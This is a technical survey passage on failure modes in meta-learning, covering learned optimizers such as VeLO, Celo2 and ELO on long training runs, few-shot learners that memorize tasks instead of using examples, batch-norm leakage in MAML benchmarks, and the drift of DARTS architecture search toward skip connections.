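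With the extended VeLO, the limit moved to about 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, it was far more effective than the tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but in runs of 200,000 steps or more it ended with a higher loss than in shorter runs. For another long task, Metz and colleagues raised the batch size to 65,000 examples to keep the number of steps within the range VeLO could handle.

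### What follows from knowing the planned length

VeLO requires the planned length of the training run as an input. When Metz and colleagues trained the same two models for planned lengths between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply just before the end of each run. VeLO had learned its own version of the learning-rate decay that a good hand-written schedule applies.

The loss may stay flat or even rise before the end of the run. On easy tasks where many optimizers reach almost zero training loss, VeLO looked slow because it left most of the reduction until the last steps. The score directly causes this because it counts only the final loss. This would be gaming if the designers had wanted a usable model at every point, but Metz and colleagues wanted a low final loss. They chose this score because, in their tests, it gave lower final losses than the more common average over the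 run.

Knowing the planned length also makes it hard to extend a finished run. Metz and colleagues tested this on 620 tasks by dividing a total of 20,000 steps between two VeLO runs, and compared four ways of starting the second:

- Letting the step count run past the original planned end was the worst option in 52% of the tests, and the loss tended to drift slowly upwards.
- Clearing the optimizer's memory and starting a new run often caused a large jump in the loss, followed by a partial recovery.
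- Keeping the memory but setting the step count back to zero was the best of the four in 25% of the tests.
- Keeping the memory and raising the planned length to the combined total was the best in 49%.

A single uninterrupted run beat the last option in only 54% of the comparisons, so it is a fairly good repair.

VeLO also struggled to take over from another optimizer. In one example, Metz and colleagues trained a classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then switched to VeLO for 12,000, and the loss jumped immediately after the switch. The run still finished better than one that used Adam throughout, but worse than 12,000 steps of VeLO from random weights. These failures are breakdowns rather than specification gaming. Meta-training always started from random weights and never went past the planned end, so no score favoured the bad behaviour.

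### Two optimizers that held up

Learned optimizers can keep working on runs longer than those they were trained on. In a 2019 study, Metz and colleagues trained a much smaller optimizer on 10,000-step runs, and it still worked when they ran it for 100,000 steps. It did not take the planned length as an input, so it could not delay progress until a planned final phase. It was also trained for a single convolutional network of about 20,000 weights, so the result is weak evidence about whether a general-purpose optimizer would keep working on runs that much longer.

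The second case is STAR, which Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022) introduced in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*. They used the noisy quadratic model to work out when an update rule is stable. For one weight with curvature $h$ and learning rate $a$, each step multiplies the error by $1 - ah$, and training is stable if this factor is between −1 and 1. With many weights, the same condition applies to the eigenvalues of the matrix that multiplies the error.

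A small violation barely shows in a short run. If each step multiplies the error in some direction by 1.0001, the error grows by 22% in 2,000 steps, which other improvements in the loss can easily hide. In 100,000 steps it grows about 22,000-fold. An outer loop that scores only 2,000 steps therefore selects only weakly against the instability, though it doesn't select for it either.

STAR builds stability into the optimizer's design instead of relying on the score. It adds a hand-written descent term to the network's output, rescales that output using recent gradient sizes, and applies weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. These changes kept the optimizer stable on longer runs and on tasks very different from the one it was trained on.

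Although STAR is stable, it reached only half of tuned Adam's speed on the median task when the VeLO team ran it on their benchmark. Without weight decay, its average speed relative to Adam fell from 1.00 to 0.41. The comparison puts STAR at a disadvantage because it was meta-trained on a single task, but it shows that an optimizer can avoid breaking down on new tasks and still be a poor choice for them.

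### Training loss or validation loss

Designers must also choose which data the score uses. Training loss measures how well a model fits the examples it learns from, and validation loss measures how well it does on examples held out from training. Because the optimizer is trained to lower whichever loss the score uses, this choice still affects how it behaves after training.

In 2019, Metz and colleagues trained some optimizers on training loss and others on validation loss. No one had trained a neural-network optimizer on validation loss before. The optimizer trained this way reached a lower test loss than tuned hand-designed methods, but it did not fully minimize the training loss. Someone who looked only at the training curves might have concluded that it was a weak optimizer, even though it was doing what it had been trained to do.

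VeLO's score used training loss, and its results on held-out data were mixed. Metz and colleagues tested it on six larger standard workloads. On validation data it clearly beat tuned Adam on two of them and matched it on two more. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, it matched the best of 20 Adam settings on training loss but overfitted severely. They suspect that this model's limited data augmentation was to blame. (Augmentation alters training images at random, for example by cropping or flipping them, so that a model cannot simply memorize them.)

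Another experiment suggests that the loss VeLO receives can also affect overfitting. VeLO normally takes the current training loss as an input. Metz and colleagues gave it the validation loss instead, without retraining it. Once overfitting began, VeLO took smaller steps and the model overfitted less. This surprised them because meta-training had never involved validation data.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used their 2026 ELO optimizers to train vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the architecture behind language models. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, did best with four random alterations per image. The learned optimizers overfitted at that setting and did best with six, which made AdamW worse. With the alterations tuned separately for each optimizer, the better ELO optimizer reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet and AdamW reached 74.0%.

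If the user wants accuracy on new images, this overfitting can be gaming, because the outer loop selected for low training loss. Further meta-training on the same score would probably not fix it. But Huang and colleagues do not trace the overfitting to the score, and an optimizer that fits the training data faster would also need stronger augmentation. One test would be to train the same optimizer separately on each score and compare the best augmentation settings for the two versions.

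### Meta-overfitting to the training tasks

Even at a run length used in meta-training, an optimizer can do well on its meta-training tasks and worse on others. VeLO's meta-training began with 17 days on the smallest tasks. Separate evaluation tasks started to show meta-overfitting during this phase, so Metz and colleagues moved to larger and more realistic tasks. When VeLO later began to diverge on some evaluation tasks, the researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint and doubled the number of tasks used for each outer update.

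The researchers caught these problems because they reserved about 100 chips to test new checkpoints on hundreds of tasks. They used the results to guide changes to meta-training, and some of the monitored tasks were also in the benchmark, so the benchmark was not a fully independent test of the finished optimizer.

VeLO was trained on a broader range of tasks but still failed on some that they didn't cover. It fell behind tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and few of its training tasks were even 5% of that size. When VeLO trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, training was unstable, and the model did worse after the same number of steps than one trained with an untuned standard optimizer on a quarter of the data per step. On a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs diverged because the signals inside the network grew without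 limit, which a small amount of weight decay fixed. In a simulated task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, VeLO did worse than Adam under one training method, and under another the robot learned only to stand still. Meta-training included no tasks of this kind, and these failures look like breakdowns of the optimizer.

Meta-overfitting also affects searches that don't use neural-network optimizers. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used evolution to search for an optimizer written as a short program. The search scored each program on a small task, and they checked the best programs on a meta-validation task about 500 times larger. At some point in each run, results on the larger task began to get worse while the search score kept improving. This happened about 15% of the way through one run and about 90% of the way through another,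 which found a better optimizer. Half of the 50 runs began to overfit early.

The search score alone would not have revealed the turning point. Chen and colleagues dealt with it by testing promising programs on progressively larger tasks and keeping those that still did well. After they simplified the result by hand, they had Lion, whose update is short enough to write out:

$$c = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad w' = w - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c) + \lambda w\big), \qquad m' = \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\,g$$

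Here $g$ is the gradient, $m$ is a running average of past gradients, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by exactly $\eta$ at each step, however large its gradient. Lion raised the accuracy of vision transformers on ImageNet by up to two percentage points. Lion does not take the step count or planned training length as input, so a long run cannot give it an unfamiliar value of either, but the user has to supply the learning-rate schedule.

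The programs that Chen and colleagues rejected are harder to classify, but ordinary overfitting describes them better than gaming does, because the remedy was to test on more and larger tasks with the same goal. They still resemble gaming in that the search selected them for features that helped on the small task and hurt on the large one.

### The 2026 optimizers

Three optimizers from 2026 use a tiny fraction of VeLO's compute, and each handles long runs differently. The table gives the longest run and the largest model each was tested on.

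| Optimizer | Meta-training compute | Run length in meta-training | Longest test | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO (2022) | about 4,000 TPU-months | 200 to 200,000 steps | over 200,000 steps | 8 billion parameters, unstable |
| Celo2 (February) | 4.5 GPU-hours | 100 to 2,000 steps | 50,000 steps | 1.3 billion parameters |
| ELO-Celo2 (July) | 6.4 GPU-hours | 100 to 2,000 steps, with restarts from saved states | 50,000 steps | 1.3 billion parameters |
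| Gradient-history optimizer (October) | 0.87 GPU-hours | 160 steps | 250,000 steps | 110 million parameters, probably failed to train |

**Celo2** hands the schedule back to the user. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trained a network to choose the direction of the update but not its overall size. In the simpler of their two versions, the network's output for a block of weights, $\Delta$, enters the update as

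$$w' = w - \eta\,\frac{\Delta}{\text{rms}(\Delta)} - \eta\,\alpha\, w$$

where rms is the root mean square, $\alpha$ sets the weight decay, and the user chooses the learning rate $\eta$ and its schedule. If the network halves its whole output, the division cancels the change. A short-horizon score therefore cannot teach it to shrink its steps over time. Some bias could remain, because the network can still give some weights in a block larger steps than others.

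In Moudgil and colleagues' test on a language model with 30 million parameters, the validation loss was 3.81 with this rescaling and 3.96 without it. Adding the rescaling only after meta-training gave 3.99, so it helped only when it was also used during meta-training. Removing the random rescaling of the training tasks' weights had a larger effect, giving a loss of 4.42.

The full version also borrows a step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer that adjusts each update matrix so that all its directions have roughly equal strength. On ImageNet, Celo2 beat tuned AdamW in a run 25 times longer than any in meta-training, and it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. (Moudgil and colleagues say VeLO was designed for low validation loss, but according to VeLO's own paper, its score was training loss.) Celo2 also beat AdamW on the 1.3-billion-parameter language model. On a 124-million-parameter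 model, the standard Celo2 did slightly worse than Muon, with a loss of 3.368 against 3.356, while a version with smaller steps in the hidden layers tied with Muon.

These results came from trying seven learning rates for each task. Celo2 performed much worse in a later comparison that used preset learning rates without tuning. On a small BERT model, which learns to fill in missing words, it reached a loss of 5.16, compared with 3.78 for Adam with default settings. On a vision transformer, it reached 15.9% accuracy, compared with Adam's 25.4%. Celo2 avoids one source of breakdown by leaving the step size to the user, but a poor choice can spoil the result.

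**ELO** keeps the learned rule but changes how meta-training covers long runs. As described earlier, Huang and colleagues restart some training runs from saved states and have the learned optimizer imitate a hand-written one at first. Raising the restart probability from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the latest step seen in meta-training from 5,153 to 91,221. Meta-training then includes step-count input values that small_fc would otherwise receive for the first time in use.

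After 50,000 steps on ImageNet, a vision transformer trained with the ordinary version of small_fc had 32.1% accuracy, while one trained with the ELO version had 75.2%. In a language-model test, imitation without restarts also brought a substantial improvement. Adding restarts helped further, and the advantage grew later in the run, as one would expect if restarts repaired a weakness at long horizons.

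Huang and colleagues also applied their method to Celo2. The resulting optimizer beat AdamW on every task they tried, and it beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. The 124-million-parameter result is weaker evidence because they had used the same task to choose the restart probability. Muon still did better on the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

**The gradient-history optimizer** comes from *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026). It stores the latest gradient and averages of older ones, with each average covering up to twice as many steps as the one before. A network sets the weight of each. In meta-training, the optimizer used six averages, which covered 63 steps. Choi and colleagues increase the number to 18 to cover a full run of 250,000 steps.

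Its score was the held-out loss over short stretches of training, so one might expect severe short-horizon bias. The design limits how far that can go. The network multiplies the combined gradient by a scale

$$s = 2\,\sigma\!\left(z_0 + 0.5\tanh q\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. After meta-training $z_0$ is a constant, and $q$ depends on the gradient history. Since the tanh term lies between −0.5 and 0.5, $s$ can vary by less than a factor of three during a run. The optimizer cannot learn the collapse in learning rate, by many orders of magnitude, that a 100-step score produced in the MNIST experiments. In one run that Choi and colleagues examined, $s$ stayed between 0.7422 and 0.7426 for one group of weights.

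The longer history seems to matter less. With only the original six averages, covering 63 steps, the results were almost the same on every task. Memory of the whole run is therefore probably not what makes the optimizer stable over long runs.

After 250,000 steps on the small BERT model, the new optimizer reached a loss of 3.40, compared with 3.74 for Adam. The two tied on a small GPT model. Both experiments used Adam for the model's input and output layers. In shorter runs against AdamW tuned for each task, the new optimizer did better on both language models but worse on a vision transformer, where its accuracy was 31.2% and AdamW's was 33.5%. VeLO beat the new optimizer on the GPT model and the vision transformer. Choi and colleagues did not compare it with Muon.

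The largest test adds little evidence because both of its runs probably failed to learn much. The new optimizer and Adam were each used to train a BERT model with 110 million parameters, and both finished with a loss of 7.41. A model 25 times smaller had reached about 3.5 on the same data.

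## Meta-learners that solve training tasks without learning from the examples

Few-shot meta-learners avoid short-horizon bias, but they can score well without learning how to learn from examples. Each training task supplies a few labelled examples and then some test questions. The outer loop scores only the answers, so a network that can answer without the examples is not penalised for ignoring them.

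A typical task is "5-way 1-shot" classification. The network gets one labelled image from each of five classes and must sort new images into those classes, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. After training on many such tasks, the network is tested on tasks built from classes that were not in its training data.

Two kinds of learner recur in this work. MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, learns a set of starting weights $\theta$. For each task it adjusts them with a few steps of gradient descent on the examples $D$. A single step gives

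$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D)$$

where $\alpha$ is the inner learning rate. The network with weights $\phi$ then answers the test questions. A conditional neural process (CNP) takes no gradient steps. One part of it condenses the examples into a summary, and another part combines the summary with each test question to produce an answer. MAML can go wrong if its starting weights already solve every training task, and a CNP can go wrong by ignoring the summary.

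### Stored poses

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* with tasks about rotated objects. Each task concerns one object, such as a particular sofa or aeroplane, which has a standard pose. The network gets 15 greyscale images of the object, each labelled with the object's angle from that pose, and must estimate the angle in 15 more. Yin and colleagues used 50 objects for training and 15 for testing.

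The network needs the examples to handle a new object, because only they show which pose counts as standard. It can handle the 50 training objects without them, by identifying the object in the test image and working out the angle from the standard pose stored in its weights. It will also do well on fresh images of those 50 objects, so the fault would show up only in tests on new objects, not in tests on held-out images of the training objects.

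Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as

$$I(\hat y^{*};\, D \mid x^{*}, \theta) = 0$$

Here $x^{*}$ is the test question and $\hat y^{*}$ is the network's answer. The left side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the examples give about the network's answer once the question and the trained weights are known. If it is zero, different examples would never change the answer. This is harmless when the question alone determines the correct answer, but it is a problem when the correct answer depends on the examples much more than the network's answer does.

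In the pose experiments, networks that memorized reached a lower training error than networks that used the examples. The outer-loop objective therefore favored memorization, so "gaming" is a fair description. More images of the same 50 objects would not help, but more objects might, because there would eventually be too many poses to store. In that respect, the failure resembles the meta-overfitting of learned optimizers.

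### Why shuffled labels hide the problem

Few-shot classification benchmarks usually renumber the classes at random for every task. A dog may be class 1 in one task and class 4 in the next, so no fixed rule from image to label can solve both. Yin and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive. A network that ignores the examples scores badly during training on these tasks, so researchers using these benchmarks had little chance to notice the problem.

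The problem appears in regression because the answers are quantities, not arbitrary class labels that can be shuffled. Yin and colleagues also describe a system that suggests medication, where each patient is a task and the medical history supplies the examples. Shuffling is not an option here either, because prescriptions can't be assigned to symptoms at random. The system could identify the training patients and prescribe accurately for them without using their histories, but then do no better on new patients than a model without meta-learning.

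Yin and colleagues isolated the cause with a toy problem in which the learner must fit sine waves of different heights from a few points. Both MAML and CNPs do this easily. When the researchers added an input that identified the height of each training wave, the CNP stopped using the examples and MAML adapted slowly.

The same thing happens in classification when each class keeps the same label across tasks. Yin and colleagues trained MAML this way on 20-way 1-shot tasks from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. It was 99.2% accurate on the training tasks before adapting to any examples, but 7.8% accurate on new characters, where guessing gives 5%.

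In *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) measured how much the shuffling contributes on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With fixed groups of five classes and fixed labels, MAML reached 30.2% accuracy on new classes. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised this to 42.7%, and drawing new groups as well raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from making the labels unpredictable, and the rest from the greater variety of tasks. Fixed labels don't always cause failure. On 5-way Omniglot tasks, MAML still reached 98.1% with fixed labels when Rajendran and colleagues stopped training at the best validation score. They attribute this to the amount of training data.

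### Making the examples necessary

Yin and colleagues' repair makes it costly to store task information in the weights. They replace the weights that process an image before adaptation with random draws from a normal distribution, whose means $\theta_\mu$ and spreads $\theta_\sigma$ the outer loop learns. They then add a penalty to the outer loss:

$$L + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathcal N(\theta_\mu, \theta_\sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\right)$$

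The penalty grows as the distribution moves away from a standard normal one, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Storing fifty poses requires precise weights, which incur a large penalty. The part of the network that adapts to the examples isn't penalized, so the network can reach a low error with a smaller penalty by using them.

An earlier version penalized the information in the network's intermediate signals instead, and whether it worked depended on the learning rate. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network could work out the angle first and pass only that through the restricted channel. A single angle takes few bits, so the network could keep the penalty low without learning from the examples.

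The table gives the mean squared error on new objects, with angles rescaled to run from 0 to 10.

| Learner | Without the regularizer | With the regularizer |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.39 ± 1.31 | 2.26 ± 0.09 |
| CNP | 8.48 ± 0.12 | 2.89 ± 0.18 |

If the angles are spread evenly, answering 5 every time would give an error of about 8.3, so the ordinary CNP had learned nothing useful about new objects. Weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, only brought its error down to 6.86.

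The MAML comparison is less reliable. Rajendran and colleagues found that weight decay had made the MAML baseline worse, and its error fell from 5.39 to 3.74 when they removed it. They also could not reproduce the reported error of 2.26, even with Yin and colleagues' published code and settings. The regularizer therefore probably helped MAML by less than the difference in the table. This objection doesn't affect the CNP result, because weight decay improved that baseline.

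Rajendran and colleagues' own repair extends label shuffling to regression. For each task they draw a random offset $\epsilon$ and add it to the answers of both the examples and the test questions. The image alone no longer determines the answer, and they prove that the uncertainty (entropy) rises by exactly that of the offset:

$$H(Y' \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) + H(\epsilon)$$

With four equally likely offsets, $H(\epsilon)$ is 2 bits, and the network must get at least 2 bits of information from the examples. Using these offsets lowered MAML's pose error from 3.74 to 2.34. In principle, a network could still memorize the 50 poses and use the examples only to tell which of the four offsets applies. Offsets drawn from a continuous range would make that harder, but they led to underfitting with MAML.

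Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, leave the labels alone and push the network to treat tasks differently. When MAML memorizes, its adapted weights come out nearly the same for every task. Pan and colleagues add a penalty based on pairs of tasks $i$ and $j$. In the version for a network with memory, which condenses the examples into a summary much as a CNP does, the penalty is

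$$\lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \left|\,\eta - \frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert}{\lVert g_i - g_j \rVert}\,\right|$$

where $h$ is the summary of a task's examples, $g$ represents the images themselves and $\eta$ is a target ratio chosen by the designer. For MAML, distances between adapted weights replace distances between summaries.

On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot with fixed labels, the penalty raised MAML's accuracy from 22.5% to 58.4%. Other settings of $\lambda$ and $\eta$ gave between 24% and 42%, and the standard deviations were around 14 to 25 points. The memory network's accuracy rose from 23% to 59% on 5-way tasks, compared with 45% for ordinary label shuffling. The error also fell in a preliminary test on poses.

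This penalty measures whether the summaries differ, not whether they help. On 10-way tasks, a simpler version that only rewarded distance raised the ratio from 0.1 to 1.3, but accuracy rose only from 11% to 12%, where guessing gives 10%. The added term could therefore improve without producing the intended result.

### Information shared between test questions

A few-shot learner can also use information that a real user would not supply. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each internal signal $a$ using the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of that signal over a batch of images:

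$$a' = \gamma\, \frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Outside training, such a layer normally uses averages saved from the training data. The standard MAML code instead computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of test questions, so the answer to each question depends partly on the other questions in the batch. Researchers call this a transductive setting.

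Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that MAML's published results relied on sharing information between test questions. They tested their own method, Reptile, with and without this sharing. Reptile moves the starting weights towards the weights reached after training on each task. Sharing raised its accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. On 5-way 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, Reptile scored 47.1% without sharing and 50.0% with it, against MAML's 48.7% with sharing. Sharing was enough to reverse the order of the two methods, though MAML's margin of error was 1.8 points.

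*TaskNorm* (Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) then took MAML networks trained in the usual way and gave them the test questions one at a time. The last column shows networks trained with the paper's replacement layer, also called TaskNorm, which give the same answers whether they receive the questions together or one at a time.

| Benchmark | Guessing | All questions at once | One at a time | TaskNorm |
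|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 20% | 98.4% | 21.6% | 94.4% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 5% | 90.9% | 3.7% | 90.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 20% | 45.5% | 26.9% | 42.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 20% | 59.7% | 30.3% | 58.7% |

The drop of 77 points in the first row overstates how much the network gained from the other questions. With a single question, the layer has only one image to average over, which never happened in training, so much of the drop is probably the network failing under unfamiliar conditions. TaskNorm gives a better estimate, because without any sharing it came within one to four points of the original scores. Nichol and colleagues found an effect of about the same size. The benchmark scores were therefore only slightly inflated, but they did not show that the network was close to useless when given only one image to classify.

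TaskNorm calculates the mean from the labelled examples and the single image in question:

$$\mu = \alpha\, \mu_{\text{examples}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mu_{\text{image}}$$

It combines the variances in a similar way. The mixing weight $\alpha$ (unrelated to MAML's learning rate) is a learned function of the number of examples and is close to 1 when there are more than about 25. TaskNorm did better on average than transductive normalization on Meta-Dataset, a harder collection of 13 image datasets where the number of examples varies and the classes can be unbalanced. Bronskill and colleagues suspect that the imbalance hurts networks that share information between questions. Prototypical networks, which classify by distance to each class's average and take no gradient steps at test time, were much less sensitive to the choice of normalization layer on Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet.

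### Models trained to learn in context

Large language models can learn a task from examples in their input without changing their weights. This in-context learning works much like a conditional neural process (CNP). Recent experiments have found related forms of memorization in transformers, the type of network these models use.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences from $K$ Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. A network can count the transitions in the sequence so far, which works for any chain, or it can store all $K$ chains in its weights and use the sequence only to identify which chain produced it. With few chains, the networks memorized them. With somewhat more, they learned the general method first and then switched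 to memorization, while the training loss kept falling. Above a second threshold, $K_2^*$, the general method seemed to last indefinitely. Below it, the number of training steps before the switch grew roughly as $(K_2^* - K)^{-2}$, so halving the distance to the threshold made the general method last about four times as long.

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in a transformer that learns linear regression from examples. Stopping training early preserves the better behaviour, as long as someone is measuring performance on new tasks.

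Gibson and colleagues' memorizing networks would not meet Yin and colleagues' definition of complete memorization, because they use the context to look up a stored task. They fail when the task is not stored.

Training data can also make the examples redundant by stating the task in words. *Watch and Learn* (2026) describes vision-language models trained on sets of images that follow a hidden rule. The training data deliberately left the rule out, and training helped much less when the rule was included. The sine-wave problem had the same flaw when an extra input identified the height of the wave. Robots that learn from demonstrations can have a similar problem. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) explains that the scene often reveals which task is under way, so the robot can fit the training data while paying little attention to its instructions.

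### Checking that the examples matter

The most direct check is to remove or scramble the examples and see whether the score drops. With MAML, this only requires measuring accuracy before adaptation. In Yin and colleagues' 20-way Omniglot test, the regularizer lowered accuracy before adaptation from 99.2% to 5.0%, which is chance level, and raised accuracy on new characters from 7.8% to 83.3%. Pan and colleagues saw accuracy before adaptation rise towards accuracy after adaptation as memorization set in, so developers can watch for memorization during training by comparing the two.

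*Watch and Learn* gives an idea of the results to expect when a model does learn from examples in context. Shuffling the images or the answers among the examples lowered the trained models' accuracy by 33 to 52 points, and removing the examples lowered it by 42 to 63. The untrained model's accuracy fell much less. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that shuffled labels pushed Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, below its score with no examples, which would not happen if the model ignored the examples.

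Comparing results with right and wrong examples is uninformative if the system can't do the task. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) made this comparison on robot controllers that take demonstrations as input. One version succeeded in 4 of 40 attempts with the right demonstrations and in the same 4 with the wrong ones. It may have ignored the demonstrations, or it may have been unable to complete the other 36 with any demonstrations.

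A meta-learner can pass the check and still do poorly on new tasks. On 5-way 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with fixed labels, Yin and colleagues' MAML scored 21.0% before adaptation, which is near chance, so it was not answering from memory alone. Yet it reached only 41.6% on new classes, and the regularizer raised that to 53.8%. In the same setup, Rajendran and colleagues found that the random seed alone decided whether MAML ignored the examples or used them in a way that failed on new classes. A transformer that uses the examples to look up a stored task would also pass, because scrambling them would disrupt the lookup. Developers therefore also need to test on tasks that played no part in training.

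Withholding only the labels at test time shows how much a benchmark depends on them. Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?*, trained a prototypical network normally, then had it group the test images by similarity without the example labels, which they used only to match each group to a class name. On Omniglot the network scored 99.1% on 5-way tasks and 98.1% on 20-way tasks, less than a point below the version with labels. On Mini-ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 57.6%. A high Omniglot score is weak evidence that a system can learn a new distinction from labelled examples, even with shuffled labels, because the network can already tell characters apart and needs the labels only to name the groups.

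A builder can detect leakage between test questions by submitting them one at a time and comparing the score with that of the full batch. Submitting them one class at a time is also worthwhile, since real batches may be unbalanced. In Bronskill and colleagues' 5-way 5-shot Mini-ImageNet test, submitting one class at a time lowered transductive MAML's score from 59.7% to 27.2%, slightly below its score on single questions.

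## Differentiable architecture search and its drift to skip connections

Architecture search takes a lot of computation if every candidate network is trained separately. Two searches from 2018 took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU-days. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reduced this to between 1.5 and 4 GPU-days by training all the candidates together inside a supernet, one large network that contains every option. But if the search runs for too long, it tends to fill the design with skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged. The final network then gets worse while the supernet's score holds steady or improves.

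### How DARTS works

DARTS (differentiable architecture search) designs a small module called a cell and builds a network by stacking copies of it. A cell has four internal nodes, each holding a set of image features. Each can take input from the two previous cells and from earlier nodes in its own cell, which makes 14 possible connections, or edges. Each edge has eight candidate operations. Four are convolutions, which slide small learned filters across the image, and two are pooling operations, which take the maximum or average of each small patch. The other two are the skip connection and a "zero" operation, meaning no connection.

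During the search, an edge applies all eight operations to its input $x$ and mixes the results:

$$\bar o(x) = \sum_{o} p_o\, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}$$

Each operation has a trainable number $\alpha_o$. The second formula, a softmax, turns these numbers into mixing weights $p_o$ that add up to one, so one operation can gain weight only if others lose it.

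Liu and colleagues split the training images in half and alternate between two updates:

1. They adjust the $\alpha$ values to lower the loss on the validation half, looking at most one training step ahead.
2. They adjust the supernet's ordinary weights $w$ to lower the loss on the training half.

The data split is important. When Liu and colleagues fitted both the network weights and the architecture parameters to all the data, the resulting network had a test error of 4.16% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.29% for the best of 24 random designs.

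After the search, each node keeps its two strongest operations, from two different sources, and drops the rest. The designers then discard the supernet's weights, stack the new cells into a larger network and train it from scratch. This network had an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10.

### Where the score parts from the goal

In the notation used earlier, $L(\alpha)$ is the validation loss of the mixed supernet, and $J(\alpha)$ is the error of the cut-down network after retraining.

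| | Supernet | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on an edge | all eight, mixed | one, or none |
| Cells | 8 | 20 |
| Channels at the start | 16 | 36 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 50 | 600 |

*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes the goal as finding the design that performs best when each candidate is trained to convergence, but DARTS never trains a candidate on its own during the search. A skip connection shares its edge of the supernet with convolutions, which are removed if the skip connection is selected.

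Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the mixture and the final design might not match. *Fair DARTS* (Chu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) examined the mixing weights at the end of four CIFAR-10 searches. The largest was about 0.3 and the smallest above 0.1. On one edge the top three were 0.176, 0.174 and 0.170, so the final design kept one operation and discarded two others with almost the same weight.

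The damage from the cut can be measured before or after retraining. The discretization gap is the accuracy lost immediately, while the network still has the supernet's weights. Performance collapse usually means that the network is poor even after retraining. *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A$^2$M)* (2025) uses the two terms interchangeably, while *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) treats the gap and the dominance of skip connections as separate problems. The distinction is useful because a small gap does not guarantee a good network. *PEML* (2026) compares ways of relaxing the choice between operations in a search scored on GLUE, a set of language tests. The ordinary softmax lost 0.7 points at the cut and a randomized version lost 0.6, but the ordinary softmax had better final accuracy.

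### The collapse

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *DARTS+*, ran DARTS on three image datasets and fully trained the designs it had reached at different epochs. On all three, the number of skip connections rose as the search went on, and accuracy eventually fell. The worst case was Tiny-ImageNet-200, which has 100,000 small training photographs. A complete search there produced a network with 46.1% error, while a search stopped at about epoch 10 produced one with 28.3%. Even a cell that DARTS had designed for CIFAR-10 had a lower error on Tiny-ImageNet-200, 30.4%, than the cell from the complete search. Changing the learning rates, the data split or the regularization of skip connections only delayed the collapse.

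Chu and colleagues ran DARTS on CIFAR-10 with four different random seeds, and skip connections had clearly begun to accumulate after 20 epochs. In the most extreme case, they took five of the eight places in a cell. Chu and colleagues also ran DARTS directly on ImageNet, using a different supernet with 19 searchable layers and seven options for each. DARTS chose a skip connection in 11 layers, in effect deleting them, and the resulting network reached 66.4% accuracy. Their own method removed only one layer and reached 75.6%, although it could also choose two operations for the same layer.

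In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) gave the clearest demonstration that the search's score can diverge from the quality of the designs it selects. They built a search space with only 81 possible designs and trained every one, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to the best design and then, at around epoch 40, moved to worse ones. The supernet's validation error did not reflect this decline.

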